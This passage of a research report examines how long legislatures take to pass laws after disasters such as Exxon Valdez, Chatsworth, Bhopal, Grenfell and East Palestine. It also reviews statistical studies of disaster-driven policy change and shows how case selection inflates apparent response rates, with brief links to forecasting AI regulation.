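| Longford gas plant explosion, Australia | 25 Sep 1998 | Victoria's major hazard regulations | 1 Jul 2000 | 21 | In part |
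| September 11 attacks | 11 Sep 2001 | US Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 Nov 2001 | 2 | No |
| Enron bankruptcy | 2 Dec 2001 | US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 Jul 2002 | 8 | No |
| Financial crisis (Lehman's failure) | 15 Sep 2008 | US Dodd-Frank Act | 21 Jul 2010 | 22 | No |
| Chatsworth rail crash | 12 Sep 2008 | US Rail Safety Improvement Act | 16 Oct 2008 | 1 | Yes |
| Grenfell Tower fire, London | 14 Jun 2017 | UK Building Safety Act | 28 Apr 2022 | 58 | No |

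The median lag from disaster to law is 19 months, and the range is one month to almost six years. Eight of the twelve laws are American, and all eight came within two years. The table includes only disasters that were followed by a law, so it doesn't show how often disasters lead to laws. It probably also understates the lags, since people seldom credit a disaster with a law that came 15 years later. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article for environmental lawyers, gives a typical list of this kind. It matches a waste dump, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez each with the statute that followed, and describes crisis and legislative response as a pattern.

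Several of the times in the table would change with a different choice of law or starting date. Congress tightened its rules on ships' radios about three months after the Titanic sank, whereas the treaty in the table, which also covered lifeboats, took 21 months. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, eight months after Enron went bankrupt but only five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a larger accounting fraud.

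### Exxon Valdez and the double hull

When the Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, Congress had been working on an oil spill bill since 1975. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), by the chairman of the responsible House committee, describes how the House had passed a version in five Congresses and the Senate had twice passed its own. The two chambers could not agree whether a federal law should override the states' clean-up funds and liability laws.

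Earlier spills had not settled the argument. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a bill the following September by 322 votes to 59, but the Senate did not act until ten days before the 1978 session ended, too late to reconcile the two versions. In 1980 Congress turned to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, and dropped the oil provisions from the resulting clean-up law, known as Superfund. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to finance an oil spill fund, but the tax could not start until another law created the fund.

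After Exxon Valdez, the House gave way on the main dispute by voting 279 to 143 on 8 November 1989 to let states keep their own liability laws. It passed the bill 375 to 5 the next day, according to *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*. The bill stalled again in negotiations with the Senate. In June 1990, the Texas Observer (1990) reported that oil interests were resisting a requirement for double hulls while a burning supertanker was leaking oil off Galveston. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, thought that the latest accidents might bring agreement. Both houses approved the final text unanimously in early August. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit the unanimous vote to Exxon Valdez and to three other spills that happened within one 24-hour period.

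A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer, with an empty space between the two. The earlier bills that Jones described were about who would pay for a spill, so the double-hull requirement seems to have been added later, like the safety review that Congress added to the drug bill after the Elixir deaths.

The double-hull requirement applied almost at once to new ships, including any ordered after 30 June 1990. Owners of existing ships got far longer. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) sets out the timetable, which depended on a ship's age and size. Single-hull ships in the largest class had to stop carrying oil in American waters at 28 years old in 1995, and at 23 from 2000. The last exemptions ended on 1 January 2015, more than 24 years after the act and almost 26 after the spill. According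 to *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014), from the American ocean agency NOAA, single-hull ships were hard to convert, and retiring them faster would have disrupted world shipping.

Congress had also told the Coast Guard to write interim rules for the older ships. A rule on emergency equipment came in 1994, and one on operating practices took effect in November 1996. In January 1997 the Coast Guard decided not to require structural changes because it found none that were both technically and economically feasible. In 2004 the single-hull tanker Athos I hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and spilled more than 263,000 gallons.

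The 2015 date overstates the delay for most of the fleet, since NOAA reports that most tankers calling at American ports had double hulls years earlier. International rules helped, as the United States proposed a worldwide requirement three months after the act and a version of it took effect in July 1993. Spills also fell before many ships had double hulls. Between 1991 and 1995 no vessel spilled more than a million gallons in American waters, the longest such period since records began in 1973. The National Research Council concluded that the double-hull section could not explain the drop, because so little of it was yet in force.

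### Chatsworth and automatic train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train collided with a freight train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Investigators concluded that the commuter train's engineer had missed a red signal, probably while sending text messages. Thirty-four days after the crash, President Bush signed a law requiring many railroads to install positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically if the crew misses a signal or goes too fast.

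The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) dates the NTSB's first recommendation on automatic train control to 1970. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had declined to require the technology because of its cost. In the late 1990s its advisory committee put the cost for the largest railroads at $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years, and the savings from avoided accidents at $500 million to $850 million.

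Congress was already moving to overrule the regulator when the trains collided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, the House had passed a bill in October 2007 with a 2014 deadline, and the Senate had passed its version on 1 August 2008 with a 2018 deadline. The final law set the deadline at the end of 2015. The crash clearly sped up the last step, but Congress would likely have passed some kind of law without it. The one-month lag, the shortest in the table, is therefore weak evidence of how fast Congress can act when it has no bill under way.

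The regulator took until January 2010 to write the detailed rule and later relaxed it, for example by letting railroads avoid the requirement on about 10,000 miles of track if they moved hazardous cargo elsewhere. Installation took much longer. Fleming (2018), in *Positive Train Control*, told the Senate that each railroad had to install more than 20 major components and make them work with other companies' trains. One freight railroad had 24 other operators on its tracks. Software defects and a shortage of suppliers added to the delay.

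By 2015 almost no railroad was ready, and many were considering halting passenger services and essential chemical shipments, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, more than 12 years after the crash, that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles.

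Before railroads finished installing train control, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight passengers. The NTSB found that train control would have prevented the derailment. Two more fatal crashes, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened after the original deadline on track where installation was still unfinished.

### Bhopal, Seveso and Grenfell Tower

The gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people within hours and thousands more later. Union Carbide, an American company, ran similar plants at home, and in August 1985 a leak at one of them in West Virginia sent more than 100 people for treatment. That December the House voted 212 to 211 to make companies report their emissions of dangerous chemicals to the public. The measure became part of a Superfund renewal that Congress already needed to pass, so the table lists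 a bill as existing "in part". Companies filed their first reports in 1988.

Other American responses to Bhopal took longer. Kerin (2015), in *The evolution of process safety standards and legislation following landmark events*, also credits the disaster with a 1992 federal standard for managing dangerous chemical processes and an investigation board that began work in 1998. The lag after Bhopal therefore ranges from two to 13 years, depending on the response.

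In 1976, a reactor at Seveso in Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, and contaminated about 17 square kilometres. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) came three years later and cited accidents in Britain and the Netherlands as well as Italy. Member states took almost three more years to agree. The directive required companies to assess possible accidents and prepare emergency plans, but each country had to write it into national law first, with a deadline of January 1984. Italy did so only in 1988, four years late and 12 years after the accident, according to *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives* (Laurent, Pey and colleagues, 2021).

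Governments amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and a chemical fire that polluted the Rhine. In *Modeling the major accident prevention legislation change process within Europe*, Vierendeels, Reniers and Ale (2011) studied a 2003 amendment. They examined official reports on three accidents and interviewed people who had watched or taken part in the legislative process. The accidents were a cyanide spill in Romania in January 2000, a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands that May, and a fertiliser plant explosion in Toulouse in September 2001.

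According to Farmer (2012), in *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)*, the Commission proposed the amendment 11 weeks after Toulouse, and it appeared in the official journal on 31 December 2003. That was 27 months after Toulouse and 47 months after the Romanian spill. A study of one amendment can trace how accidents contributed to it, but not how often accidents change the rules.

The Grenfell Tower fire spread through combustible cladding on the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The government banned such materials on new residential blocks above 18 metres from December 2018, 18 months after the fire. The Building Safety Act, which created a new regulator for tall residential buildings, became law almost five years after the fire. Neither measure removed the cladding already on other buildings, and after seven years owners had not started work on many of them.

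### Disasters that have no law yet

Any list of completed laws leaves out disasters that may still lead to one. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the lag is longer than the time elapsed so far. Kerin gives the example of the 2008 explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia. Seven years later, the American workplace safety agency had still not issued its proposed rule on combustible dust. The Argo Merchant spill was also a censored case in early 1989, when more than 12 years had passed without a comprehensive law.

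Leaving out accidents that have not yet led to a law makes governments look faster to respond than they are. Suppose three accidents led to laws, after 6, 12 and 24 months. Three others, which happened 18 months, five years and ten years ago, have not yet led to any. A researcher who drops those three gets a median lag of 12 months and finds that every accident led to a law within two years.

To keep them in, the researcher works out the share of accidents still without a law at each step, using only those still under observation:

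- At 6 months, one of six accidents gets a law, which leaves 5/6 without one.
- At 12 months, one of the remaining five gets a law, which leaves 4/5 of them.
- At 24 months, three accidents remain under observation, because the most recent happened only 18 months ago. One gets a law, which leaves 2/3 of them.

Multiplying the fractions gives 4/9, or 44%, of accidents still without a law after two years. The estimated chance of a law within two years is therefore 56% instead of 100%, and the median lag is 24 months instead of 12. Medical researchers use this method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It assumes that recent accidents will turn out like older ones, and it cannot show whether the remaining accidents will eventually lead to a law.

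### What makes enactment faster

In the table, the median lag is about 10 months for the four disasters with a bill already before the legislature and about 22 months for the six without one. Twelve selected cases cannot establish the size of this effect. Congress also passed laws quickly after September 11 and Enron without a ready bill, and it passed no comprehensive law after the Argo Merchant spill even though it had one.

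It is also harder to tell whether a disaster caused a law when the bill was already written. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England killed 28 people on 1 June 1974, and the Health and Safety at Work Act became law on 31 July. Brice (2010), in *The explosive effect of accidents in the chemical industry*, says the disaster led to the act. But Parliament was already considering the bill, and Kerin suggests only that the explosion influenced its requirements. Some of the laws that followed disasters most quickly may be ones that would have passed anyway.

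An existing agency can help if it has the power and the will to act, as the SEC did after the Flash Crash. The Federal Railroad Administration, by contrast, had studied train control for years but opposed a mandate. Longford falls between these cases because Australia had published a national safety standard for hazardous plants in 1996, but no state had adopted it. After the explosion there killed two workers and cut off most of Victoria's gas for about two weeks, the state turned the standard into law in 21 months, which Kerin considers extremely quick.

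Knowing the cause of a disaster does not guarantee a quick response. Investigators identified the Seveso plant as the source of the dioxin within weeks, and the danger of Grenfell's cladding was apparent almost immediately, yet these two cases have the longest lags in the table. After Bhopal, a law that made companies disclose their emissions did not depend on knowing how water got into the tank, which nobody has proved.

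The evidence on victims' groups is weaker still. Grenfell's survivors and bereaved families organised within weeks and campaigned for years, but the main law came slowly. Congress acted within five weeks of Chatsworth, before victims could have built a lasting organisation. Such groups may do more to keep a slow reform alive than to speed up a quick one, though these cases cannot show whether that is true.

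Public inquiries can supply the content of a law, as the royal commission on Longford did when it recommended adopting the national standard. They can also give a government a reason to wait, but Parliament passed the Building Safety Act more than two years before the Grenfell inquiry published its final report in September 2024. Much of the act's design came from a separate review of building regulations, which reported in May 2018. Turning the review's recommendations into law took almost four years.

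## Statistical studies of whether disasters change policy

The previous section's table includes only disasters that led to laws. Several research teams instead start from a full list of events and ask whether policy changed more in places hit by an event than in places hit less hard or not at all. They need this comparison because governments also change policy in years without disasters.

### Natural hazards and disaster policy

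*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test, covering 85 countries. It uses governments' ratings of their own progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan adopted in 2005 to reduce the damage from natural hazards. In up to four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on each of the plan's 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and education. The study measures policy change as the change in each country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015.

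The study used data on 10,976 natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011, taken from the international disaster database EM-DAT. It compared each country's number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011 with that country's long-term averages, because a storm that is routine in one country may be exceptional in another.

According to the published counts, 63 countries (74%) improved, 6 stayed the same and 17 got worse. These add up to 86, one more than the sample of 85, so at least one count is wrong. The error makes little difference, because the share that improved is 73% or 74% whichever count is one too high.

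The sample excludes nine countries with no recorded event in 2007–2011, so every country in it had at least one. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and on most measures they improved slightly less. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that disasters led to better policy 74% of the time. Most governments reported progress on a plan they had already agreed to carry out, and they would probably have reported about as much with fewer disasters. A forecaster would make the same mistake by counting how many countries passed an AI law within two years of an AI incident, if most of them were going to pass one anyway.

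The study has several weaknesses. Officials graded their own governments. The database included events with as few as ten deaths or 100 people affected, so many of the 10,976 events were probably too small to be focusing events. The disasters also happened in the same years as the first set of scores, so a government that reformed soon after a flood in 2008 could have raised its starting score and then shown little improvement. The design is therefore better at detecting slow responses than fast ones.

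Countries also varied widely around the average. Japan and Chile both had economic losses several times their usual level. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country, and Japan reported none, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. But the scores cover only measures to reduce disaster risk. Daniel Nohrstedt points out in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that they therefore exclude the change in Japan's energy policy after Fukushima.

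The same research group later found a positive effect in some cities. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, compared 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported for 2018 and 2019. Costlier disasters led to more measures against the same type of hazard, but only in countries with stable politics and governments that appoint people on merit. The number of deaths had little effect. Many of the measures, such as crisis plans, were not binding. Richer countries lose more money in disasters and have more capacity to act, so wealth may explain some of the apparent effect of losses.

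### Votes in Congress after disasters

Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* tests whether disasters increase legislators' support for regulation. It covers five disasters, including Three Mile Island, and uses 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002. Kahn identified 15 votes on measures tied to the disasters and compared them with the same members' votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

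Members were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster-related votes. Support was 15 points higher than usual on measures tied to the Love Canal waste dump, but 27 points lower on those tied to Chernobyl. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to increase their support, particularly those who received little money from corporations.

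Kahn suspects that after a disaster, committed environmentalists see an opportunity and propose stronger measures than usual, which lose the votes of moderates. The sponsors' records support this explanation. Sponsors of disaster-related measures had voted for the environment about 73% of the time, compared with 57% for other sponsors. In the votes where Kahn knew the sponsor, accounting for this record reduced the drop in support from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

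Bolder bills probably account for much of the overall drop, but perhaps not all of it. A sponsor's voting record is only a rough guide to how demanding a bill is, and one of Kahn's own comparisons is evidence against this explanation. The House voted in 1975 and again in 1987 on similar proposals to make the nuclear industry pay more of the cost of an accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened in between. Of roughly 130 members who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and five switched to support. Twelve years of other political change could explain some of this shift, but a bolder bill is not an obvious explanation.

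Kahn stressed in a news item, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), that lower support for individual measures did not mean less regulation. Congress still passed Superfund after Love Canal and the Oil Pollution Act after Exxon Valdez, and the 15 votes studied exclude the nearly unanimous ones.

Two studies found that legislators' support for environmental legislation rose after weather disasters. *Climate-related natural disasters and voting behavior* examined 44 years of Senate votes and found that senators supported more environmental legislation after unusually high loss of life in their states, but not after unusually high economic losses. The effect lasted about two years. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress whose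 districts suffered a hurricane between 1989 and 2014 were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation the following year. Their increased support persisted, unlike that of the senators.

These results are compatible with Kahn's because both later studies compare members by what happened in their own state or district, whereas Kahn compared different measures before the whole House. Most of the members who responded to hurricanes held safe seats, had long experience or already had strong environmental records. Those who responded also did worse at the next election, which gives members in competitive districts a reason not to do the same. The disasters seem to have made existing supporters more active, which is not enough to pass a law if they are a minority.

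### Mass shootings and gun laws

American states allow a cleaner test, because fifty legislatures write laws on the same subject and mass shootings occur in their states at unpredictable times. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws on firearms from 1990 to 2014. They counted shootings unconnected to gangs or other crime that killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the attacker. They compared the change in legislation in states that had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

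A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state the following year by 15%, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused 0.13% of gun deaths in the period studied. By a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 gun murders outside mass shootings.

States enacted about 9% more firearm laws, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

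The researchers hired people to read summaries of the laws, without knowing the state or the party in power, and judge whether each law loosened or tightened gun restrictions. In the year after a shooting, the number of loosening laws rose by 115% under Republican-controlled legislatures but did not change significantly under Democratic-controlled ones. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of tightening laws, except that both parties passed more of them after shootings that killed ten or more people. This last result depends on only 11 cases.

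A single shooting can lead a state to both tighten and loosen its gun laws. Within weeks of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The following year it allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. One Republican representative argued that armed staff could stop an attacker.

The 115% rise is from a small base. Two readers classified each law and agreed only 52% of the time, and the researchers discarded the laws on which they disagreed. The average state passed fewer than one law a year that both readers classified as tightening or both as loosening, so a doubling among these laws probably means about one extra law or less. The study also counts a minor exemption and a major reform as one law each.

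The method compares each state with the others, so it cannot detect a reaction that happens across the whole country. New York passed a gun law a month after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut, for example, but the method would not count that law as an effect of the shooting. The researchers found no significant effects on neighbouring states, but a shooting that receives national coverage may influence distant states as much as nearby ones.

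In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chen and Kappelman used votes from 2011 to 2022 and a gun-control group's ratings of more than 15,000 bills to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive on guns. Ninety of these legislators represented districts where one of 53 mass shootings took place, and on average their positions hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval excludes shifts larger than about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. School shootings and shootings with nine or more deaths had no significant effect either.

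John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate, represented Sandy Hook and helped to pass a strict gun law after the shooting there. His score also moved sharply towards restriction. But Chen and Kappelman found that scores moved this much just as often among legislators who had no shooting in their districts, so his case is not the clear counterexample it had seemed to be.

They also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had experienced a shooting. One Republican recalled being warned by the party that every tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm the story, but it suggests why a legislator might want to respond to a shooting and still vote as before.

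Chen and Kappelman recalibrated the scores each year against a general measure of each legislator's ideology, so the scores may miss much of any shift that an entire legislature made together. Their finding is therefore strongest as evidence on whether a shooting sets local legislators apart from their colleagues.

The two gun studies are consistent if shootings change what legislatures discuss more than they change what legislators want. The majority party decides which bills advance, so if it already favours looser laws, it can use the attention to pass them. Luca and colleagues add that gun-rights supporters were better organised than their opponents in this period and more likely to write to politicians or give money.

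### Corporate scandals over two centuries

Corporate scandals provide a much longer record, though many are frauds that built up for years before anyone exposed them. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, used newspapers and legal records to identify 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. They did not match regulations to particular scandals, so the ratio of regulations to scandals (48%) is not a response rate.

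They instead used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past scandals help to predict new regulation once past regulation is taken into account. Scandals did predict later regulation in the full sample, and in 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately. But regulation also predicted later scandals in 15 countries.

The second result has several possible explanations. Companies may move their misconduct into areas the new rules do not cover, or officials may fail to enforce the rules. A new rule can also turn conduct that nobody had reported into a recognised offence. Hail thinks the results cast doubt on whether regulation serves the public, but the results cannot show how many scandals would have occurred without regulation.

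A Granger test shows which series tends to move first, but something else could still drive both. The researchers controlled for financial crises, inflation and economic growth. The journal had also accepted their design before they had results, which left them less room to choose a method that gave a striking answer.

The tendency for scandals to come before regulations appears only after 1946 and disappears in the early 1970s. From 1970 the 26 countries together averaged 33 scandals and 15 regulations a year, so many that it is hard to tell which led to which. Researchers will have the same difficulty with AI if incidents and new rules both become routine.

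### Extreme weather and climate policy

Much of the comparative work since 2022 concerns climate policy, and most of it finds no effect on mitigation (cuts in greenhouse gas emissions). Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, examined national, international and subnational policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither unusual temperatures nor natural disasters led to mitigation reforms. According to Research2Reality, a science news site, the only significant link was with the climate funding that developing countries received. Rowan acknowledges that the study may miss slower effects.

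Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, suggest why a disaster might reduce climate mitigation. A disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, but it also destroys wealth and creates urgent rebuilding work, which competes with mitigation for money and officials' time. In their model, mitigation falls when the lost wealth and rebuilding work outweigh voters' added worry, which can happen after the most severe disasters.

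Galanis and colleagues give the example of eight storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Finland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more weather disasters than normal that year, and over the next decade they passed fewer mitigation laws than twelve other countries. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and it is a weak one, because the storms also hit some of the comparison countries and a count of laws doesn't measure how strong they are. Finland and Denmark, for example, introduced two of the world's first carbon taxes in the early 1990s.

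*Silver Lining to Extreme Weather Events?* uses data from 2008 to 2017 and finds that extreme weather led to stronger climate action in highly functioning democracies, but not in other countries. This resembles the finding that cities respond to costly disasters where national government is stable and competent. However, *Revisiting the role of disasters in climate policy-making* (Nohrstedt and Parker, 2024) describes the effect of disasters on climate policy as contested.

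Climate policy may be an unusually hard test of whether disasters change policy. After a flood, a city can protect itself with better drainage, but cutting its emissions would do almost nothing to prevent the next flood. Governments seem more willing to act on the immediate hazard than on its distant cause. After an AI accident, they might require a fix for the visible failure without restricting the development of more capable systems.

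### How reliable the response is, and which way it goes

| Study | Events | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nohrstedt and colleagues, countries | Natural hazards | Self-reported disaster policy | No improvement linked to disasters |
| Nohrstedt and colleagues, cities | Natural hazards | Protective measures | More after costly disasters, in some countries |
| *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* | Five environmental disasters | House votes on related measures | Lower support on average |
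| Gagliarducci and colleagues | Hurricanes | Support in Congress for environmental bills | Higher among members from affected districts |
| Luca and colleagues | Mass shootings | State gun bills and laws | More bills; more loosening laws under Republicans |
| Chen and Kappelman | Mass shootings | Legislators' positions on guns | No measurable shift |
| Hail and colleagues | Corporate scandals | New regulations | Scandals predict regulation in 14 of 26 countries |
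| Rowan | Extreme weather | Climate mitigation policy | No reforms |

Disasters most reliably increase attention to the event itself. In Kahn's study, congressional hearings on nuclear accidents and oil spills rose sharply after the disasters, then fell. Three Mile Island was mentioned 52 times in hearings during the 1979–1980 Congress and three times during the 1987–1988 Congress. Television coverage of guns rises after mass shootings, especially the deadliest. Luca and colleagues found that each extra hour of coverage was associated with about 13% more bills.

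This attention does not always spread to the wider problem. In *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action*, Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024) found that extreme weather did not lead political parties in nine European countries to pay more attention to environmental policy. They studied 260,000 press releases from 68 parties, according to LSE. Green parties did respond, but only briefly, as Galanis and colleagues note. Peter Howe's review of public opinion research found that disasters and unusual temperatures had limited and inconsistent effects, according to the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*.

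New laws follow disasters much less reliably. None of these studies gives the share of disasters that lead to a policy response, because they estimate how far events raise policy activity above its usual level. An average effect near zero can also hide a few very large responses, such as Chile's. But the studies show that a forecaster should not assume a typical disaster will lead to a new law, even if it receives heavy coverage.

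The evidence that the party in power determines the direction of policy change comes mainly from one study of one issue in one country. Gun policy divides American parties unusually sharply, and they have no equally settled positions on AI. The possibility still matters when counting responses to AI accidents. After a cyberattack by an AI system, for example, a government that favours rapid development might loosen restrictions on AI for defence, much as Florida armed teachers. That response would be binding, so a count that ignored direction would treat it the same as a ban.

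## How the choice of cases distorts the base rate

Luca and colleagues started from every mass shooting above a certain size, then looked for new laws. People who argue about AI accidents usually start from a few famous disasters, many of which are famous partly because a law followed. Even if most new regulatory statutes follow tragedies, a forecaster needs to know the share of tragedies that are followed by new statutes.

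### How memory inflates the response rate

Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has 1,000 serious accidents and 100 of them, or 10%, lead to a law. Someone compiling a list from memory includes 90% of the accidents that led to a law but only 20% of those that did not. The list then has 90 accidents that led to a law and 180 that did not. Its response rate is 90 out of 270, or 33%, which is more than three times the true rate even though every entry is accurate.

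The error grows as the compiler forgets more failures:

| Share of failures on the list | Share of successes on the list | Response rate on the list | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 67% | 10% |
| 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The calculation is easier with odds. The true odds of a law are 1 to 9. A case that led to a law is 4.5 times as likely to get onto the list as one that didn't (90% against 20%), so the odds on the list are 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, a rate of 33%. Anyone who knew the 4.5 ratio could work backwards from a list to the true rate, but compilers rarely know how many cases they have forgotten.

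### East Palestine and the rail safety bill

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that a defective wheel bearing overheated and 38 cars came off the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, crews deliberately burned the chemicals in five tank cars, which sent a dark cloud over the town. Nobody died, but the derailment stayed in the national news for weeks.

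Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced a Railway Safety Act within a month, and its prospects looked good. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 10 May 2023, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*, but that Congress ended without passing it.

Senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026, when Vance was vice president. It would add safety checks and require two crew members on a train (Spotlight PA, 2026). On 21 May a House committee put it into the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. Congressman Deluzio's office called this the most momentum the cause had seen in years and said President Trump supported the rail bill (*Three Years After East Palestine Train Derailment*, 2026).

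The transport bill then stalled. In July the Transportation Secretary asked the Senate to attach the rail measure either to the full bill or to a temporary extension of existing transport law. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, a key committee chair, leaned against adding it to an extension. On 2 September Trump signed an extension that runs to 11 December, according to Jeans-Gail (2026) in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*.

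In October the News and Sentinel, a West Virginia newspaper, complained in its editorial *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026) that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment. The bill it welcomed would only raise the pay of federal rail inspectors. Davis wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) that by 6 November the full House had still not debated the transport bill and was unlikely to do so before a new Congress met in January. Wood reported in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (2026) that on 2 December transport groups were still waiting for both another extension and a long-term law.

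Congress had passed no rail safety law 46 months after the East Palestine derailment. A researcher who allows two years for Congress to act would count the case as a failure, while one who allows five years would have to treat it as censored until February 2028.

### Sandy Hook and the Equifax breach

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a proposal to extend background checks to gun sales online and at gun shows, six votes short of the 60 it needed. Congress did not pass a major gun law until June 2022, nine and a half years after the shooting.

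President Biden signed that law a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. At least a dozen other shootings between Sandy Hook and Uvalde had each killed ten or more people, but someone who remembers only Uvalde will record one shooting and one law. The federal government made smaller changes after some of the other shootings. In March 2018, for example, Congress pressed agencies to report more records to the background-check system, after the Air Force's failure to report a conviction had let a man buy the guns he used to kill churchgoers in Texas. The response rate depends on whether such a law counts as a response and whether one law can count for several shootings.

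Data breaches rarely appear on lists of disasters that changed the law. In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a breach in which hackers had stolen personal data on about 147 million Americans. They had got in through a software flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months. Equifax had known for almost six weeks, but legislators and the public learned of the breach at the same time, so it roughly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Eight years later the United States still had no general federal law requiring companies to protect personal data or tell people about breaches.

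Adding these three cases to a list of famous successes would not correct its bias, because they are well-known failures, also chosen for their outcome. Any list is most likely to omit accidents that legislators never discussed and few people remember.

### Coverage, credit and definitions of success

The response rate also rises if a researcher counts only events that received heavy attention. American trains derail more than 1,000 times a year, and most people have heard of only a few of these derailments. In a hypothetical case where one accident in ten gets heavy coverage, a third of those lead to a law, and no others do, the response rate is 33% for accidents with heavy coverage and about 3% for all accidents. Either figure can be useful, but someone who uses the higher one must also estimate how likely an accident is to get heavy coverage.

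Campaigners can also create attention, as Kefauver's staff did with the thalidomide story in 1962. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* includes Ralph Nader's report on car safety among the events that writers credit with new laws. A report counts as such an event only if people notice it, so a list of influential reports leaves out the ones that were ignored.

Another error is to credit an event with a rule that was already in progress. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) announced in January 2024 that freight railroads must give crews emergency breathing equipment on trains carrying chemicals that are dangerous to inhale, under a subheading that began "After Norfolk Southern derailment in East Palestine". But Congress had ordered the rule in 2008, in the law it passed after the Chatsworth crash, and the agency had first proposed it in 2010. The agency published a revised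 proposal on 22 March 2023, less than seven weeks after the derailment. The accident may have revived a neglected rule, but an agency would normally need more than seven weeks to write and clear such a proposal.

In April 2024 the agency also required most trains to have at least two crew members. According to E&E News, the East Palestine derailment gave this rule new urgency, but crew size had been part of the rail safety debate for a decade. The agency had proposed the rule in July 2022, before the derailment, and the train that derailed had three people on board.

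Neither rule dealt with overheating wheel bearings, so a count that treats any legal change as a success would overstate the derailment's effect. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Escape Breathing Apparatus Standards* (2025) delayed the breathing-equipment rule by a year because manufacturers could not supply enough devices, giving large railroads until March 2026 to comply and the smallest until September 2026.

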